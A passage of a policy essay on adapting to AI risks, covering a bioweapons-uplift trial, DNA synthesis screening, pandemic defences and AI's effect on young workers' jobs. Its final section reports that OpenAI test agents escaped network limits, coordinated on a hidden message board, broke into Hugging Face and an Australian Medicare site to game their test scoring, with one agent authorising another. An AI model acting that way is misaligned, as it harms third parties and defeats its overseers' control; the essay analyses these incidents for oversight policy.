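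The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduction in success of about a quarter, although some benefit was more likely than none. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because video shows hand skills better than text.

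The trial is moderately reassuring about mid-2025 models, because a lack of practical skill still held most beginners back, even in a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a workspace, which the trial left out. However, an attacker could study the tasks outside laboratory sessions, which participants could not do.

The trial doesn't show how much 2026 models would help the same people, because its last session was on 22 August 2025, 13 months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill in using AI are all improving. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

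Repeating the trial would help, but it would be slow. Almost eight months passed between the trial's first session and the date on the paper. If AI capability doubles every four months, a government that waits for such a result learns about models from two doublings earlier. Researchers measure that doubling time mainly on computer tasks, so models' biological skill may grow faster or more slowly.

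### DNA screening: wide support and a long delay

Synthetic DNA is one of the materials an attacker might need, and specialist companies make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening can stop an attack before anyone is infected, and it works whether the customer's knowledge came from an AI model, a textbook or a university course.

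The idea of nucleic acid screening is more than twenty years old. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts with the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA companies used it voluntarily. The paper describes the history since then as a series of reactive steps.

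In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the health department's notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027, but if it had been issued on time with the same phase-in period, it would have done so by about July 2026.

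The new policy is much stricter than voluntary screening. Staff at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describe its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

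Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy elsewhere. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and according to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that don't screen. Only Congress can close this gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027, with binding rules within a year. Even on that schedule, the rules would arrive about two and a half years after OpenAI's "High" rating.

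Organised opposition doesn't explain the delay. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). They warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode (quoted in Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support in both parties but names congressional gridlock as an obstacle. A measure that imposed costs on a powerful industry would probably take longer.

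Screening also has to reach most of the market, including suppliers abroad. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own policies, and Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of providers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The three write from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and helped pay for the laboratory trial.

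Coverage of 80% would not mean 80% protection, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

### Stockpiles, surveillance, vaccines and cleaner air

Other defences limit the damage once a disease is spreading, whatever its origin. Toner's list for the adaptation buffer includes stocks of protective equipment, disease monitoring, and vaccines and treatments. Cleaner indoor air is another option. The Covid-19 and 2009 flu pandemics give some idea of how long each defence takes to build.

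| Defence | Documented case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | US policy, from the order of May 2025 to full force in October 2027 | 29 months |
| Protective equipment | US respirator stock after the 2009 flu pandemic | Not rebuilt after 10 years |
| Disease surveillance | US wastewater network, from launch to public national data | 17 months |
| Vaccine | Covid-19, from published genome to first authorisation after a large trial | 11 months |
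| Cleaner indoor air | US ventilation standard for infection control | About 7 months to write, before any building changed |

Respirators, the tight-fitting masks that filter the air, protect health workers and others who can't stay at home. They work even if no one has identified the germ. A government with a stockpile can send them out within days. The United States drew down its stockpile in 2009 and never properly rebuilt it. In March 2020 officials estimated that it held about 1% of what the country would need in a year of severe pandemic. Factories could have refilled the stockpile several times over in the decade between, but it didn't get the money and attention it needed.

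Surveillance helps health authorities notice an outbreak earlier, so they can isolate cases and start on a vaccine sooner. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national system for testing sewage in September 2020 and began publishing its data in February 2022. The system looked for a known virus, but a new germ is harder to find because laboratories have to notice something they weren't looking for.

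Vaccines and treatments reduce illness and death, but most work against only one disease or a few related ones, so much of their development can't start until an outbreak does. Britain authorised the first fully trialled Covid vaccine, an mRNA vaccine, in December 2020, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Even that speed depended on years of earlier research on related viruses. Toner suggests working in advance on a universal flu vaccine, drugs that act against many viruses, and infrastructure for scaling up vaccines or treatments quickly. US policy has partly moved in the opposite direction, with the health department winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025.

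Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can remove or disable germs in shared rooms, so fewer people catch a disease even before anyone has identified it. ASHRAE, the American professional body for heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for this in July 2023. The standard is voluntary unless an authority adopts it, and building owners have to pay for the equipment. Cleaning the air in most of a country's schools, offices and hospitals would take far longer than writing the standard.

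A four-month buffer is too short for any programme in the table. But for biology, there has already been more than four months of warning. A government that had started when OpenAI issued its rating could have refilled a respirator stockpile and set up a wastewater network before the screening policy takes full effect.

### Are these defences worth having whatever AI does?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker who has the information for a biological attack must still complete many steps, such as obtaining materials and equipment and applying practical skill. Society can intervene at those steps now, without strong controls on AI development. They propose better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps. They write that such measures "help regardless of whether biorisks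 are from AI."

The claim resembles the case for the early repairs on the Thames, which paid off under almost any forecast of the sea. A measure is worth having whatever AI does if

benefit against natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks without AI ≥ cost.

Even without AI, stockpiles, surveillance, vaccines and cleaner air have a stronger case than DNA screening, because natural pandemics will happen anyway. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary winter infections, although the cost across a whole country could be very large. Screening does nothing against a natural outbreak, so its value depends entirely on how likely somebody is to misuse synthetic DNA. There is still a good, though narrower, case for screening without AI, because concern about such misuse dates from 2002, long before chatbots, and the 2025 order that led to the new policy was about the safety of biological research in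 general.

A measure can pass this test and still go unfunded, as the respirators did. Passing shows only that a measure is better than nothing, not that it will be ready in time or that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A serious objection to a strategy based on resilience is that a release of a contagious disease could kill millions of people before anyone had learned anything from it. Computer users could learn from the worms of the early internet because they could clean their machines and start again, but no later spending would bring back the dead. In climate terms, that loss is beyond a hard limit to adaptation. Toner accepts much of this objection and concedes that her own strategy could fail.

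The reply rules out waiting for the first attack and improving defences afterwards. It makes building defences early more urgent, but it is also a reason not to rely on them alone, because everything in the table except screening works mainly after the release, when some of the harm can't be undone.

How far this justifies restricting AI depends on how likely such an attack is, and there is little evidence about that. The laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into capable virologists. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on expected harm need a stronger justification when less restrictive alternatives exist. This is reasonable, but a screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027 isn't an alternative to restrictions for preventing an attack in 2026. Their argument becomes stronger as the defences come into use.

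Governments can also learn about dangers without waiting for a disaster. In 2002, scientists demonstrated one such danger by synthesising poliovirus. Trials with novices and tests of DNA suppliers can also provide harmless warnings. So far, however, governments have acted much more slowly on these warnings than on disasters. More than twenty years passed between the poliovirus demonstration and a federal screening requirement, but governments had a Covid vaccine within a year once people were dying.

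Until the defences are ready, restrictions on the models have to provide some of the protection. Anthropic runs automated filters on the models it treats as CB-1, and can have them working on the day of release. These filters protect only against misuse of Anthropic's own models. The broader filters on Opus 5.5 also limit access to biology research that could be used for good as well as harm, which may include some work on vaccines and treatments. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by offering Mythos 5.1 to approved life scientists, with safeguards designed for their work.

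## Jobs: adaptation when capability is fast and adoption is slow

AI can't displace many workers until many employers use it, whereas one person with a capable model can attack a network. Widespread adoption usually takes years, so the case that society has time to adapt is strongest for jobs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also favour resilience as the answer to misuse, made that case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if models improve very fast.

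### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate methods, applications and adoption. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies use them to make applications, which are products such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and it spreads through an economy only as people change how they work. Most effects on jobs come from adoption, so unemployment needn't jump when a benchmark score does.

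They name several things that slow AI down on its way from the laboratory to the workplace:

- **Safety.** Mistakes in medicine or criminal justice are costly, so organisations test new systems slowly and regulators add requirements. Of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, most still used decades-old statistics. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.
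- **Reliability.** A system can do a task well most of the time and still fail too often to work alone. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because developers could only extend their road tests step by step.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** Staff know a great deal about their organisation that nobody has written down. Developers may have to adapt a product to each sector, or even each firm.
- **Reorganisation.** Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

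Narayanan adds the case of radiology in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. A health service that had followed his advice would be short of radiologists today, so adapting too early to a bad forecast has drawbacks too, as does building a flood barrier too high.

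A new AI model can reach millions of people in a day, whereas electricity needed wires and motors. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can have access to a model without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

### What the adoption figures measure

The US Census Bureau asks a national sample of firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). Over those eight months, a time horizon that doubles every four months would have quadrupled. If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031.

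Earlier figures aren't comparable with the 18%. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports a rise from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. But the Census Bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. As the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the question has covered any business function since November 2025, so part of the jump to 18% comes from the new wording.

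The share of firms using AI also understates how many people work with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts adoption at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows, from the same survey, that about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI by August 2026, compared with more than a third of the largest. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a separate survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. None of these figures distinguishes a firm that drafts an occasional email with AI from one that has reorganised a department around it.

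Governments can use firms' stated plans to anticipate average AI adoption about six months ahead, but not to tell which workers it will affect. Around the turn of the year, those plans implied that adoption would reach 22% within six months, which is roughly what happened. The Federal Reserve found that plans for the first half of 2025 had also been accurate.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

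Payroll records provide the clearest sign of harm. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations into five groups by how much language models could take over or speed up their tasks, then tracked employment in each group by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

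Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers opened mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and dismissals contributed little. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

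The three economists present these results as a description and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. Others blame something else:

- The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), thinks junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT. He suspects remote work.
- Researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder to train new staff, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*.
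- Google economists pointed to interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The gap for young workers was about 18 percentage points. Allowing for interest rates left it unchanged, and allowing for remote work reduced it to 15 points. Education had a larger effect, with a gap of 9 points among occupations with similar shares of graduates. With all three factors included, the gap was 8 points, and the margin of error included zero.

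The education result is hard to interpret. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, or AI may affect their jobs most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap also widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

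### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same harm in the government's monthly household survey. They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because unemployment in this group always rises when new graduates start looking for work. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. None of the comparisons showed a significant rise.

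The official unemployment rate excludes graduates who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was related to how easily people in an occupation can work remotely, which supports Deming's side of the dispute.

Fairlie and Wu's method is good at detecting a sudden jump in 2026. If AI had been raising unemployment gradually since 2023, the earlier summers would already include some of the effect, and the increase in 2026 would look smaller. According to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, summer unemployment among graduates has ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. Fairlie and Wu don't rule out larger effects later.

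The Stanford gap and the flat unemployment rate can both be real. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't counted in the exposed occupations or among the unemployed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP data fell only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. The unemployment rate doesn't show how much pay or training the graduate has given up.

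### How a slow average can hide a group with no notice

Young workers in exposed jobs are such a small group that their job losses barely change overall employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers therefore reduces the total by at most about 0.6%, while total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published the pattern in August 2025, when the gap was already 15%. A government that waited for such data would have started work after most of the harm so far had happened.

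Freelance writers had even less notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labour platform, where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Clients stopped posting some of the work, which they could do without reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that copywriters and translators have lost a substantial number of jobs.

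Researchers disagree about which young people are worst off. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that in exposed occupations, the number of workers under 30 and the number without degrees both fell, while the number of graduates rose. If that is right, help aimed only at graduates would miss many of those affected.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to identify who would cope worst with losing a job. They scored 356 occupations, covering 96% of the American workforce, on workers' ability to move to other work. Brookings explains that the score uses savings, age, transferable skills and the number of jobs nearby. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adjust. But 6.1 million people, mostly in clerical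 and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs.

This gives governments a place to start before any layoffs. However, exposure doesn't mean that a job will disappear, and an occupation's average can hide poor or isolated workers within it. The index also measures how well people could recover from losing a job, whereas the Stanford data suggest that young people are failing to get one, and the savings of workers already in a well-paid profession don't help graduates who can't enter it.

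### Whether AI agents could shorten adoption

Some barriers to adoption exist because people have to learn a tool and rearrange their work around it. AI agents might avoid these barriers. An agent that can use a firm's existing software and read its files could take over work without anyone reorganizing it, and could write the code needed to connect itself to old systems. Adoption would then speed up as capability improved, and the slow spread of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

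Software offers evidence on both sides. Companies have used AI to patch their own code quickly, while the volunteers who maintain open-source projects have fallen behind. Spending also suggests faster change than the Census figures do. TechRadar reports that median monthly AI spending per employee has doubled since the end of 2025, so firms that already use AI may be using it much more, which wouldn't show up in the share of firms using AI.

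Safety rules and legal liability still apply however capable an agent is, and managers are cautious about using AI for difficult work. Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* and randomly assigned managers questions about either standardised or complex tasks. Managers asked about complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale to use AI instead of hiring a junior, and they thought human oversight was more important.

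But employers can cut hiring before AI does any of the work. The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, most of all at entry level. Their firms may not follow through, but a company can cancel a graduate intake in one budget round, even if its forecast proves as wrong as Hinton's.

Slower adoption could greatly reduce the loss of paid work. In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer paid hours. It also lowers their costs, which creates work by letting them expand and by making new products worth developing. The losses come first because expansion takes time. A sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by about 0.25% and recover after about seven years.

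Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company. Their result depends on the assumption that firms expand slowly. If firms could expand instantly, total hours wouldn't fall even after a sudden gain. Data on American workplaces up to early 2026 show no relation between exposure to AI and job creation or loss. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that this fits both their slow case and a world in which AI has no effect on employment. The model is more useful as a reason to care about speed than as a forecast, since in it the same total change does about 18 times as much damage when it comes all at once.

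### How long labour policies take

Past programmes show how quickly governments can put different kinds of help in place.

| Measure | Case | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Higher unemployment benefits | US pandemic law, March 2020 | Weeks in most states, about two months for some self-employed people |
| Subsidised first jobs | Britain's Kickstart scheme, July 2020 | 4 months |
| Wage insurance | US scheme for older workers, August 2002 | 12 months |
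| Retraining | US Trade Adjustment Assistance | Up to 2 years for each worker |
| New school curriculum | England's review, July 2024 to September 2028 | About 4 years |

Unemployment benefits come fastest because the payment system already exists. Even so, in 2020 Congress added the same $600 a week to everyone's benefits, partly because many states' computers couldn't calculate a supplement as a share of each person's previous wage. Governments could replace those computers now, without knowing which jobs AI will affect.

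Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. The American scheme covered workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign competition, and paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers on either side of the age threshold in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total, enough for the scheme to pay for itself. Congress nevertheless let the wider programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, stop accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

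The same programme paid for retraining, with mixed results. An official evaluation by the research firm Mathematica in 2012 found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years later. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to stricter or more lenient officials, which isolates the programme's effect better. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. At the recent rate, AI capability would double six times during a two-year course, so a skill that employers want at enrolment could be much less useful by graduation.

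New curricula take even longer to affect the workforce, because the first pupils taught them still have to finish school. Most students who completed a four-year degree in May 2026 chose it before ChatGPT existed.

Workers in the energy transition have had more time. Germany passed a law in 2020 to close its last coal plants by 2038, with payments to support older workers until they receive their pensions. But long notice doesn't guarantee a good new job. *Workers and the Green-Energy Transition* (Curtis, O'Kane and Park, 2023) found that fewer than 1% of American workers who left polluting jobs moved into green ones. The energy researcher writing in Resources wants job training to match growing industries. That is harder with AI, because people in a coal region at least know which plant will close, while nobody can say when clerical jobs will end.

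### What help can repair after a job is lost

Unlike in a pandemic, governments can usually learn from the first people to lose their jobs and help those who lose theirs later. Benefits can replace much of the lost income within weeks, but they don't restore a career. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s still earned about 25% less than expected some five years later.

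People who start work in a bad year recover better, but slowly. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less, a loss that took around ten years to fade. They recovered in an economy where firms had started hiring juniors again. If AI permanently takes over the simpler tasks that juniors learn from, new graduates may not recover in the same way.

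The quickest measures mostly miss people who never got a first job. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, and wage insurance requires an old wage to compare with the new one. Subsidised jobs do reach these people, and Britain's Kickstart scheme created such jobs within months. However, the National Audit Office found in 2021 that the government couldn't be sure how many of them would have existed anyway.

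Employers may eventually suffer too. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will train the experienced workers they still want if AI does the work juniors used to learn from. A firm that hires no juniors in 2026 will not have trained anyone with five years' experience in 2031, and would have to recruit them from rivals that may have made the same cut.

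## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: harm during a developer's own tests

Attackers and employers can use a capability only once they have access to it, but AI agents can cause harm while their developer is still testing them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Nobody had told them to. Hugging Face had no warning, although OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour weeks earlier.

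### From the first signs to the public reports

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and it runs them with reduced safeguards to measure the model's full ability. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access or contact with one another. They got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

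| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages on an improvised board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service; it makes repairs and resumes tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
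| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

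Two models took part. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", but explained a week later that it was an internal prototype never meant for the public. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, which OpenAI was running with fewer safeguards than the customer version has.

The outside investigators were two METR employees and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were trying to pass their test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring, and they attacked Hugging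 Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or how OpenAI investigated the attack, so the record of what its staff noticed and when comes only from the company.

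### Why there was no adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer helps only if the harm comes after the capability has spread. This attack happened before outsiders had any access to the main model. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the path to harm went from development to use without diffusion.

Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been predicting. But the company didn't know that a model with these abilities was being tested, and even after containing the attack it couldn't tell whether the model was commercial or open-weight. Outsiders never knew about the capability while it was still contained.

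Toner counts on developers' tests for early notice, but this test caused harm before anyone outside could learn from it. Testing less would reduce that danger but delay warnings about misuse, so it would be better to contain the tests more securely.

OpenAI itself had enough time to stop the tests before the attack. Its staff saw the first signs about six weeks before, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before. Stopping a test is quick. OpenAI began stopping the active tests on 19 July, the day an alert led it to investigate. However, the leaders handling the problems of early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. The signs are clearer in hindsight, but OpenAI agrees that some should have led to an earlier response.

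OpenAI also had software for monitoring models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop a test, but far too little for a company like Hugging Face to rebuild its defences.

Defenders may still have a buffer against people who deliberately use AI for similar attacks, because the July attack gave them public warning. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

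### Twelve weeks to deliver a warning

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the agent was researching spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble getting the figures, it went beyond the public material.

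The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August, while reviewing past tests because of the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
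| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | At least 29 days |
| From the email until agency staff saw it | About 36 hours |
| From the email until the agency took the site offline | 5 days |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office was told | 9 days |

The government was also slow to respond, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. But even an instant response would have closed the site only five days sooner, and earlier detection would have helped much more. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

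ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since the company was reviewing billions of agent runs. But the checking didn't produce a settled account. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of the month, A News reports, OpenAI said the model had accessed them. A short notice in August, with corrections later, would have let the agency close the site about four weeks earlier.

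If OpenAI had noticed the break-in within a few days, it would also have had a warning almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and could have reconsidered its tests. It is doubtful that it would have reconsidered them, because it let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

By mid-September OpenAI had promised to publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Australia now plans to make reporting compulsory. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a new regulator and a time limit for reporting harm caused by AI, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties, which gives them less reason to keep quiet. The government plans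 to introduce legislation in 2027 and has not yet said what the time limit will be.

A reporting deadline can help only after someone has noticed the incident. In the Medicare case, it would not have shortened the first delay of up to 54 days.

### What adaptation to loss of control could include

Toner limits her case for adaptation to misuse. New technologies have often given stronger tools to people who would misuse them, and societies have usually adapted over time. But people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, so she is "much less sanguine" about adaptation as an answer to AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control.

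Takeover is also a risk from the most advanced models, which few companies can build. If Toner is right that governments can control these models more easily than a fixed capability, limits on development are most practical for the danger that adaptation handles worst. The July attack was far from a takeover, since OpenAI could still shut its models down, but the danger also began inside the developer.

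In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) list adaptive measures for a gradual loss of control. In this process, companies, governments and armies hand more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer supervise the results. They offer the list to illustrate their framework and don't claim that the measures would be enough.

| Measure | Type | Could it be in place beforehand? |
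|---|---|---|
| Limit automation of high-stakes decisions until systems prove trustworthy | Avoidance | Yes, by law |
| Require human oversight of high-stakes decisions | Defence | Yes, if people can still stop the system |
| Audit important AI decisions before acting on them | Defence | Yes, if auditors can keep up |
| Protect whistleblowers | Defence | Yes, by law |
| Ensure that AI systems act as people wish, even when people can't supervise them | Defence | Research can start, but nobody knows when it will succeed |
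| Remove harmful AI decision-makers from important roles | Remedy | The legal power can, but removal must still be possible |
| Share reports of incidents | Remedy | Yes, but there must be an incident to report |

Governments and companies could therefore set up six of the seven in advance. The fifth has no known lead time. It also changes the AI system itself, so it fits better with capability-modifying interventions than with adaptation.

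The July attack exposed weaknesses in several of the other measures. Human oversight failed on 27 June, when staff looked into an alert and left the test running. During the attack, one agent hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent gave permission. Auditing was difficult even after the attack, because Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long records to read and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Whistleblower protection helps only if staff realise that what they have seen is dangerous.

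Removing the models took longer than an emergency might allow. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert that started the investigation, it found and shut down another version. These models were on systems the company controlled, and removing a model that had copied itself to other people's computers would be much harder.

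The slow process that Bernardi and colleagues describe might leave time to correct such failures, but a sudden escape by a more capable system might not. Sharing reports afterwards would help little if people had permanently lost control.

### Limited damage and ordinary security

The two incidents can also be read in a more reassuring way. Hugging Face detected the attack and had begun to contain it before OpenAI identified its own agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

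The damage in Australia was small too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Medicare site held aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

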